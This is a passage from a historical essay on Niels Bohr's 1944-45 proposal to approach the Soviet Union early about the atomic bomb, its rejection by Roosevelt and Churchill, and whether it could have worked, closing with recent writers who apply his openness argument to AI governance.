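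Some historians connect this view of the bomb as both a threat and an opportunity with complementarity, the idea Bohr proposed in 1927 to make sense of quantum mechanics. A physicist can set up an experiment to measure an electron's position or its momentum, but no single setup can measure both at once. Bohr held that physicists need both descriptions even though they cannot combine them in a single picture. He applied the idea well beyond physics. When he received a Danish order of knighthood and needed a motto, he chose *Contraria sunt complementa* (opposites are complementary). Wheeler saw complementarity in Bohr's work for an open world as well as in his physics.

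The link to complementarity reasonably describes how Bohr tended to think, but it explains this sentence only loosely. Measurements of position and momentum exclude each other, whereas a danger can be both frightening and useful. Bohr didn't mention complementarity in the published passages, and the argument works just as well without it.

Oppenheimer offered two other parallels. One was Bohr's view that love and justice are complementary. Oppenheimer did not explain how this applied, but he may have been thinking of the need to be generous to an ally while insisting on safeguards. The other was a remark Bohr made only once, as a joke, that he had in mind "another experimental arrangement". What a physicist observes of an electron depends on the apparatus, and Oppenheimer thought Bohr similarly meant to change the situation in which governments dealt with one another.

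This second parallel is relevant to the argument because, if Bohr was right, the Soviet government's past behaviour was a poor guide to how it would respond to an offer unlike any it had received. That is an answer to people who were sure the Russians would refuse, but not a reason to expect them to accept.

### Why the offer had to come early

Bohr acknowledged that this might seem the worst time to make commitments about a secret weapon, because almost every country was fighting for its life. The enemy was still strong, and even after its defeat, which he regarded as certain, the Allies might quarrel.

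Bohr argued that the bomb could do most to create confidence in the circumstances of 1944. They offered "quite unique possibilities", which the Allies might lose if they waited for the war to develop further and for the bomb to be finished. He therefore wanted "an early initiative from the side which by good fortune has achieved a lead". The Americans and British had to move first because only they had something to reveal, and by revealing it voluntarily they could remove a cause of distrust before it did any harm. This argument is a political judgment that depends on the assumption that the alliance gave the three governments more goodwill to work with in 1944 than they would have later.

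The published passages of Bohr's July 1944 memorandum contain no request to delay or give up using the bomb against an enemy. He wrote that the initiative need not interfere with the project's "immediate military objectives". In 1950 he recalled urging that cooperation should begin "before there could be any question of use of atomic weapons", but that concerned the timing of the talks.

Perhaps the hardest problem in Bohr's argument was that control required trust, but a government could not sensibly trust a partner that might be arming in secret, and it could not rule that out without control. Bohr proposed that the Allies start by discussing what each was prepared to give up. Only then, he wrote, would any of them be able to "assure themselves of the sincerity of the intentions of the others".

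He didn't explain why this would work, but he probably reasoned that any government can declare friendship, whether or not it is honest. A government that plans to build bombs in its factories has much more reason to keep foreign inspectors out of them. Its response to a specific request would therefore be some evidence of its plans, and the Americans and British would not have to trust the other side before asking. The evidence would be imperfect, since a government could refuse in order to protect other secrets, or promise inspections and later obstruct them.

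Bohr wrote that there were many reasons to think other countries would welcome the approach and cooperate loyally in enforcing the controls. The only inducements he described were common security and a share in the industrial benefits of atomic energy. The published passages contain no plan for what to do if other countries refused. He added that only "the responsible statesmen" could know what was politically possible, so he left the most doubtful part of the argument for Roosevelt to judge.

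### The country Bohr did not name

In the published passages, Bohr wrote about "partners", "the various powers" and "the united nations", and did not use the words "Soviet Union", "Russia" or "Stalin". In 1944 "the united nations" meant the countries allied against Germany and Japan; the organisation of that name did not exist yet.

Several phrases in the memorandum make little sense unless Bohr meant the Soviet Union. He warned that the Allies might quarrel after the war because of "conflicting attitudes towards social and economic problems". He wanted to remove distrust among the powers whose "harmonious collaboration" would decide "the fate of coming generations". He proposed that the side in the lead, which was the United States and Britain, take the initiative, so he must have had another country in mind to receive it. Of the other Allies, only the Soviet Union was powerful enough to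 be a serious rival after the war.

There is also more direct evidence that Bohr meant the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer allowed that Bohr's talk of different economic and social systems might have extended to India, Africa and China, but said it was "overwhelmingly clear that he had Russia in mind". Aaserud writes that Bohr wanted to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it. Anderson had named the Russians when he put the case to Churchill in March 1944. The American Institute of Physics's catalogue entry for *Niels Bohr letter to Franklin D. Roosevelt, 1944* mentions postwar problems between the United States and the Soviet Union. The letter may be the follow-up of 7 September 1944, which a Soviet physics journal printed in translation in 1985.

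Bohr may have named the Soviet Union in the parts of the memorandum he did not publish. In his open letter of 1950 he still avoided the name, even when writing about the present, and referred instead to "countries where new social structures are being built up in temporary seclusion", so he could well have removed a plainer reference from the wartime document.

### What a first approach would have contained

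Bohr suggested in the July 1944 memorandum that personal connections between scientists of different countries might provide "preliminary and non-committal contact", but he did not describe the "early initiative" in the published passages. Oppenheimer associated the idea of contact through scientists with the note Bohr sent after meeting Roosevelt in late August, but it was already in the July memorandum.

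Bohr was more specific in March 1945, shortly before the San Francisco conference that founded the United Nations. In the first consultations, he wrote, it should be necessary to ask only what each partner's attitude would be if the possibilities opened up by physics, "which in outline are common knowledge", became real enough to require exceptional action. The partners would then have time to consider the advantages of an agreement and the consequences of refusing one before they discussed specific concessions and technical proposals.

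This shows that early disclosure was far from giving away the bomb. An envoy could have asked Bohr's question without describing a design or a factory, or saying how much active material the Americans had made. The wording alone would not have revealed that the project existed, but a Soviet official who heard the question from Roosevelt's representative in 1945 would surely have guessed. Oppenheimer and Aaserud both describe a more open approach. In Oppenheimer's version, Roosevelt or someone with his authority would have talked to Stalin about the future, and the public would have learned about the bomb only after the governments had reached an understanding and the weapon existed.

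Even this limited disclosure would have told the Russians that a large effort to build a bomb was succeeding, which could have helped a Soviet physicist persuade his government to pay for another. Bohr himself had known the principles of fission as well as anyone, and had still thought a bomb impracticable until Chadwick told him that the Americans were building one. Bohr's argument depends on this help to the Russians being small compared with the benefit of early talks. He had some reason to think it was, since he had taken Kapitza's letter as a sign that they were already interested.

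The March memorandum also gives Bohr's clearest explanation of why the same offer would be worth less later. The Allies could still raise the matter "in a spirit of friendly advice". If they waited, especially until other countries were well advanced with their own preparations, the approach might look like "an attempt at coercion", to which no great nation would submit. An American request to inspect Soviet factories would seem more coercive if the United States had just shown it could destroy a city than if it were an ally whose project was still unfinished.

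Bohr's own plan involved some pressure, since he wanted the partners to consider "the consequences of a refusal". An early offer would have made that pressure less threatening without removing it. Bohr finished the memorandum on 24 March 1945, less than four months before the first test of the bomb.

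## How was the proposal received, and could it have worked?

Bohr met Roosevelt at the White House on 26 August 1944. According to Aaserud, the President expressed strong appreciation of Bohr's ideas and promised to raise them with Churchill at their next conference, in Quebec. The blogger johnw, in *The thinkability of nuclear weapons*, retells Aage Bohr's account of the hour-and-a-half conversation. Roosevelt told Bohr not to let Churchill's reaction discourage him, because Churchill often took a hard line at first and came round later. Roosevelt also thought Stalin might be enough of a "realist" to see the advantages of cooperating.

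Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt "enormously encouraged", as Oppenheimer recalled in the talk edited by Meade, though Bohr never quoted anything the President had said. *The art of science* (Bičák, 2009) records John Wheeler's memory that Bohr had put the problem to Roosevelt "as man to man". All this evidence of Roosevelt's agreement comes from Bohr's side.

On 7 September Bohr wrote to thank the President and gave two more reasons for urgency. He thought news that the American work was succeeding might have leaked, and that even "scanty" information would probably have made other countries intensify their efforts. Once Germany was beaten, its nuclear expertise would presumably also become available to all "the great victorious nations". Bohr didn't name the Soviet Union in this letter either. *On the fortieth anniversary of the victory of the Soviet people* (1985), from a Soviet physics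 journal, prints the English text.

Bohr also suggested that scientists who had worked together before the war might help convey "how much would be at stake", with full regard to security. Oppenheimer thought this note "may have had unhappy consequences". Oppenheimer may have missed the similar suggestion in the July memorandum because his copy was shorter. He read three paragraphs to his audience as the memorandum's last, but in the text that Bohr printed, the suggestion comes directly after them.

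The September wording went further than the July wording because the scientists would now explain something to their foreign colleagues as well as contact them. Bohr had recently been invited to Moscow, so this could have looked like a request to talk to Russian physicists about the bomb. Oppenheimer offered no evidence that either leader read it that way.

### The Hyde Park aide-mémoire

After the Quebec conference, Roosevelt and Churchill discussed the bomb at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State. On 18 or 19 September (the copies differ) they initialled a short note, which appears in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). They rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb so that countries could agree on how to control it. The subject would remain in "the utmost secrecy". When a bomb was ready, "it might perhaps, after mature consideration,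 be used against the Japanese", who should receive a warning that the bombardment would continue until they surrendered. Britain and the United States would keep working together after the war, for military and commercial purposes. The two leaders also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities and steps to ensure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

Churchill wrote to Cherwell that Bohr ought to be confined, or at least made to see that he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Aaserud attributes the suspicion mainly to Kapitza's letter and, to a lesser extent, to Bohr's talks with Frankfurter, who had no clearance. Cherwell and Anderson defended Bohr. On 22 September, Bush and Cherwell told Roosevelt that Bohr had contributed to the project and supplied valuable information about German work. Bohr remained free, but he never regained access to the President.

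Roosevelt did not show the aide-mémoire to any of his advisers, according to the US Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*. Someone then misfiled the American copy because it contained an unfamiliar code name. American officials did not learn the document's terms until June 1945, two months after Roosevelt's death, when the British told them.

### Three versions of the proposal

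Roosevelt and Churchill rejected a suggestion that Bohr had not made. "Bohr did not want to tell the world about anything," Oppenheimer said. Bush wrote down another version of Bohr's proposal after the meeting on 22 September, at which Cherwell had described Bohr's interview with Churchill. Bush was unsure of it and hedged his summary with "I believe" and "I judge".

| | Bohr's own proposal | The suggestion in the aide-mémoire | Bush's summary |
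|---|---|---|---|
| Who would be told | Allied governments, above all the Soviet one, in confidence | The world | Not specified |
| When | Before the bomb was finished | Not specified | Immediately |
| Use in the war | No interference with military aims | Not mentioned | A threat against Germany |
| Control afterwards | All the partners, with openness about industry and arms | An international agreement | Britain and the United States |

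Bush's summary nearly reverses Bohr's position on postwar control. The source of the threat against Germany is unclear. Bohr proposed nothing of the kind in the published passages of the July memorandum or in his September letter, where he wrote that the war had probably removed the danger of a German bomb. Cherwell had supported Anderson's plan in March and should have known what Bohr wanted, so the confusion may have been Bush's. The idea that Bohr wanted general publicity also lasted, and the official history in Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* still describes him as advocating "full publicity".

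This misunderstanding probably made little difference, although Oppenheimer blamed the outcome on it. Anderson had described the real proposal to Churchill in March, including the approach to the Russians, and Churchill had refused. Roosevelt had received the memorandum and listened to Bohr for an hour and a half. Both men worried about Bohr leaking information to the Russians, so a more accurate description of his plan was unlikely to persuade them to inform Stalin.

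Bush's views were much closer to Bohr's than he realised. At the meeting Roosevelt spoke of sharing everything with the British after the war. Bush thought that too close a partnership with Britain could damage relations with Russia, but he felt unable to say so in front of Cherwell. He and Conant had separately been urging Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, to consider postwar control. They then wrote Stimson an analysis estimating that the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three or four years. They thought countries might prevent an arms race by freely exchanging scientific information under an international organisation with access to every atomic laboratory, industrial plant and military facility.

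They differed from Bohr mainly about timing. Bush told Roosevelt that there should be "a full disclosure of almost all aspects" when the war ended or the bomb was used, whereas Bohr wanted to approach the Soviet Union confidentially before then. Neither Bush nor Stimson forwarded the analysis to Roosevelt.

### Why Churchill and Roosevelt refused

Churchill thought that a British and American monopoly would secure the peace. He told Bush that unless the two countries worked together, "Germany or Russia might win the race" and use the weapon for blackmail. He also had to protect Britain's partnership with the United States. The historian Barton Bernstein (1975), in *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945*, explains that Roosevelt had restricted exchanges with Britain in December 1942, partly because he mistakenly believed that a treaty obliged the British to pass American atomic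 secrets to Moscow. He relaxed the restrictions in 1943 after Churchill assured him that Britain would not even tell the Russians that the research existed. Proposing to tell them now would have revived the fear that had nearly lost Britain its share in the project.

Telling Stalin about the bomb could also have led him to ask for the details. Churchill later imagined Stalin thanking his allies for the news and asking to send an expert the next morning. Kimball (2022), in *The Atomic Bomb and the Special Relationship*, thinks Roosevelt also worried that telling Stalin about the bomb and then refusing him the details could cause a quarrel. Barton Bernstein adds that while the project was officially secret, the Russians could not ask about it without admitting that they had spied. Bohr's plan to start by asking only about each government's attitude would have postponed the problem, but Roosevelt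 would still have had to decide how to respond to a request for details.

Both leaders may also have underestimated the bomb. Churchill allegedly told Bohr it was "just going to be bigger than our present bombs" and would not change the principles of war. Conant believed Roosevelt had "only fleeting interest in the atom". If these accounts are right, Bohr failed to convince them of his first premise, on which the rest of his argument depended.

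Roosevelt's intentions are harder to establish than Churchill's, because he can't have been candid with both Frankfurter and Bush. Frankfurter reported that the President was "worried to death" about the bomb and wanted to explore safeguards, but Roosevelt told Bush in September that he had professed ignorance when Frankfurter raised the subject.

Barton Bernstein concludes that Roosevelt was practising "genial deception" on Bohr and Frankfurter. He points out that Roosevelt never acted on Bohr's programme or expressed interest in it to any associate. In June 1944 Roosevelt agreed with Churchill to seek joint control of the world's uranium and thorium ores, and in September he agreed to keep the Russians out. The historian Martin Sherwin, whom Bernstein quotes, similarly writes that if Roosevelt was really so worried about postwar relations with the Soviet Union, "he took no action to remove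 the potential danger".

This is good evidence about Roosevelt's policy but weaker evidence that he was insincere, since he could have been worried and still put off a decision. On 31 December 1944 Stimson told him that they should not confide in the Russians until they were sure of "a real quid pro quo", and Roosevelt said he thought he agreed. According to Mackenzie King, the Canadian prime minister, Roosevelt told him in March 1945 that "the time had come to tell them" how far the work had gone. Bernstein doubts that Roosevelt was being straightforward, but accepts that he might eventually have exchanged information for Soviet concessions, perhaps in eastern Europe. Bohr wanted concessions too, in the form of openness, but thought the Americans and British would have to move first to get them.

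### What Stalin knew, and what he did

Soviet leaders had known about the project since 1942, according to *The Manhattan Project*. In September 1943 Stimson warned Roosevelt that spies were "already getting information about vital secrets" and sending it to Russia. So by the time Bohr wrote his memorandum, Roosevelt knew that the Soviet government had discovered the project he was hiding from it, though he did not know how much it had learned.

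Stalin gave little weight to what his spies told him about the American bomb. Holloway, in *Stalin and Intelligence*, compares his distant treatment of these reports with his handling of the warnings before Germany invaded in 1941. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British group at Los Alamos who was spying for the Soviet Union, later reported that the Americans planned to test a bomb on 10 July 1945 and to use it against Japan if it worked. In its account of Holloway's research, Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) concludes that Stalin and his closest colleagues still did not understand how much the bomb would matter in international relations. Kimball, citing Holloway, writes that Soviet scientists had told Stalin that developing a bomb would take ten to twenty years.

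In June 1945 the committee that Stimson had set up to advise on atomic policy recommended telling the Russians about the bomb before using it. It added that Harry Truman, who had succeeded Roosevelt in April, might suggest later talks on making the weapon "an aid to peace". At the Potsdam conference on 24 July, Truman walked over to Stalin without his own interpreter and mentioned a new weapon of unusual destructive force. He did not mention control or future talks. Stalin replied that he was glad and hoped the Americans would use it well against Japan. The History Reader's *How Much Did Stalin Know?* cautions that the exact words are unknown because nobody involved made a transcript at the time.

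Truman's exchange with Stalin was not a trial of Bohr's proposal, because Truman had a tested weapon, expected to use it within weeks, and asked Stalin for nothing.

Stalin's attitude changed after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. He told Igor Kurchatov, the physicist leading the Soviet project, "Ask for whatever you like. You won't be refused." David Holloway said in the American Experience interview *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima* that Stalin and the Soviet leadership saw the bombing as directed against their country. This fits Bohr's warning in March 1945 that a late approach would look like coercion. But if Stalin saw an attack on Japan as a threat to himself, he might also have been suspicious of a friendly offer a year earlier.

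### Would an early offer have made a difference?

Telling Stalin about the bomb would probably not have kept him from building one unless it had led to an agreement that stopped him. But Bohr had assumed from the start that other countries could build a bomb, and telling Stalin nothing did not prevent it either. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Bush and Conant's estimate of three or four years was close, while General Groves had expected the Russians to need twenty. The danger in Bohr's plan was that Stalin might have used long negotiations as cover while his scientists worked. Bohr proposed inspection to guard against this, but it would have protected the Americans only if Stalin had let the inspectors in.

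Early disclosure could also have reduced the Americans' lead. Stalin had treated his spies' reports with detachment, but a statement from Roosevelt might have convinced him, and he might have made the bomb a priority a year earlier. How much time that would have saved is uncertain. The Soviet Union was still fighting Germany and had little money or material to spare in 1944, so Stalin could not have given Kurchatov the resources he gave him after the war.

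Telling the Soviet Union also risked losing bargaining power, which Stimson hoped to exchange for concessions. In practice the monopoly gained the United States very little. Kimball quotes Henry Kissinger, later US Secretary of State, who judged that by the end of Potsdam the bomb "had not made the Soviets more cooperative". Roosevelt could not have known this in 1944, though, and it was reasonable for him to expect the bomb to help in negotiations.

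Bohr's case was weakest on whether Stalin's government could have accepted openness, because he was asking a police state to let foreigners see its factories and military preparations. According to Oppenheimer in The New York Review of Books, Bohr knew that the Communists disdained the truth and that an open world would be out of character for the Soviet Union. That was why he wanted to consult the Russians so early, while they were allies defending an invaded country. At Potsdam even Stimson, who had been considering international control for months, wrote that no control organisation could work if it depended on a state ruled through secret police. By September he had changed his mind again and urged an open approach to Russia.

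The later negotiations do not show whether Bohr's proposal could have worked. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control under the United Nations. By then the Americans had bombs, and Kimball writes that the plan would have left the United States as the only country able to make them. The Soviet Union had good reason to refuse those terms, but it might have refused better ones too.

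There is some evidence that a Soviet government could accept inspection. In an abstract for the Open World Conference, the American physicist Frank von Hippel describes how, between 1986 and 1989 under Mikhail Gorbachev, American seismologists monitored the main Soviet test site and another group visited a closed plutonium reactor in the secret city of Ozersk. Evgeny Velikhov, Gorbachev's adviser, had suggested the monitoring to von Hippel in 1985 at a Copenhagen conference on Bohr's open world. Von Hippel concludes that Bohr was right about the need for openness. His examples show that Soviet secrecy was not permanent, but they come from four decades later, when the country had a reforming leader and a large arsenal. They are weak evidence of what Stalin would have done when he had no bomb.

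Oppenheimer said that nothing he knew of Stalin's behaviour gave "any shred of hope" that early action would have changed history, but he stressed that Bohr had meant the offer to change the situation in which Stalin would be acting. He also thought the attempt might have been good for the United States, by freeing Americans of a "rather sleazy sense of omnipotence" and of their delusions about how well secrecy worked. Kimball also thinks success was unlikely, but asks whether the two leaders lost an opportunity.

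An offer could have been worth making even with a poor chance of success, provided that a refusal did little harm. The main harm would have been whatever time Stalin gained by taking the bomb seriously sooner. But the Americans would have learned how he responded before using it, and he would have had one less reason to think they had built it against him.

### The case in writing about AI

Some recent writers have applied Bohr's argument to artificial intelligence. In his Open World Conference abstract, Wæver sets out how researchers could judge the value of openness for each technology separately. They would ask whether the danger grows when more people have the technology, or whether transparency would reduce it, and would consider the risks of both a sudden crisis and a long arms race. Klaus Mølmer, a quantum physicist who spoke at the same conference, finds that long passages of Bohr's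 1950 letter still fit if one replaces nuclear technology with AI or quantum research. He is mainly concerned about restrictions on scientific collaboration and considers the dangers of these fields less imminent than those of nuclear missiles.

Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She cites Bohr's appeals to Churchill and Roosevelt as examples of radical ideas that leaders took seriously in a crisis, and thinks such examples can widen the range of policies people will discuss. Following an earlier study, she groups Bohr with later planners who wanted countries to surrender the technology to an international organisation. But in the published passages of the July memorandum, Bohr proposed openness and supervision, and did not ask governments to give up their plants.

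The difference matters for anyone using Bohr as a model for AI, because supervision works only if inspectors can find what they are looking for. Bohr thought they could, since making uranium and plutonium for bombs took a special industrial effort. Hatz notes that critics of the nuclear analogy consider AI much harder to detect. Other researchers she reviews propose controlling the supply of advanced computer chips, physical objects that governments can track.
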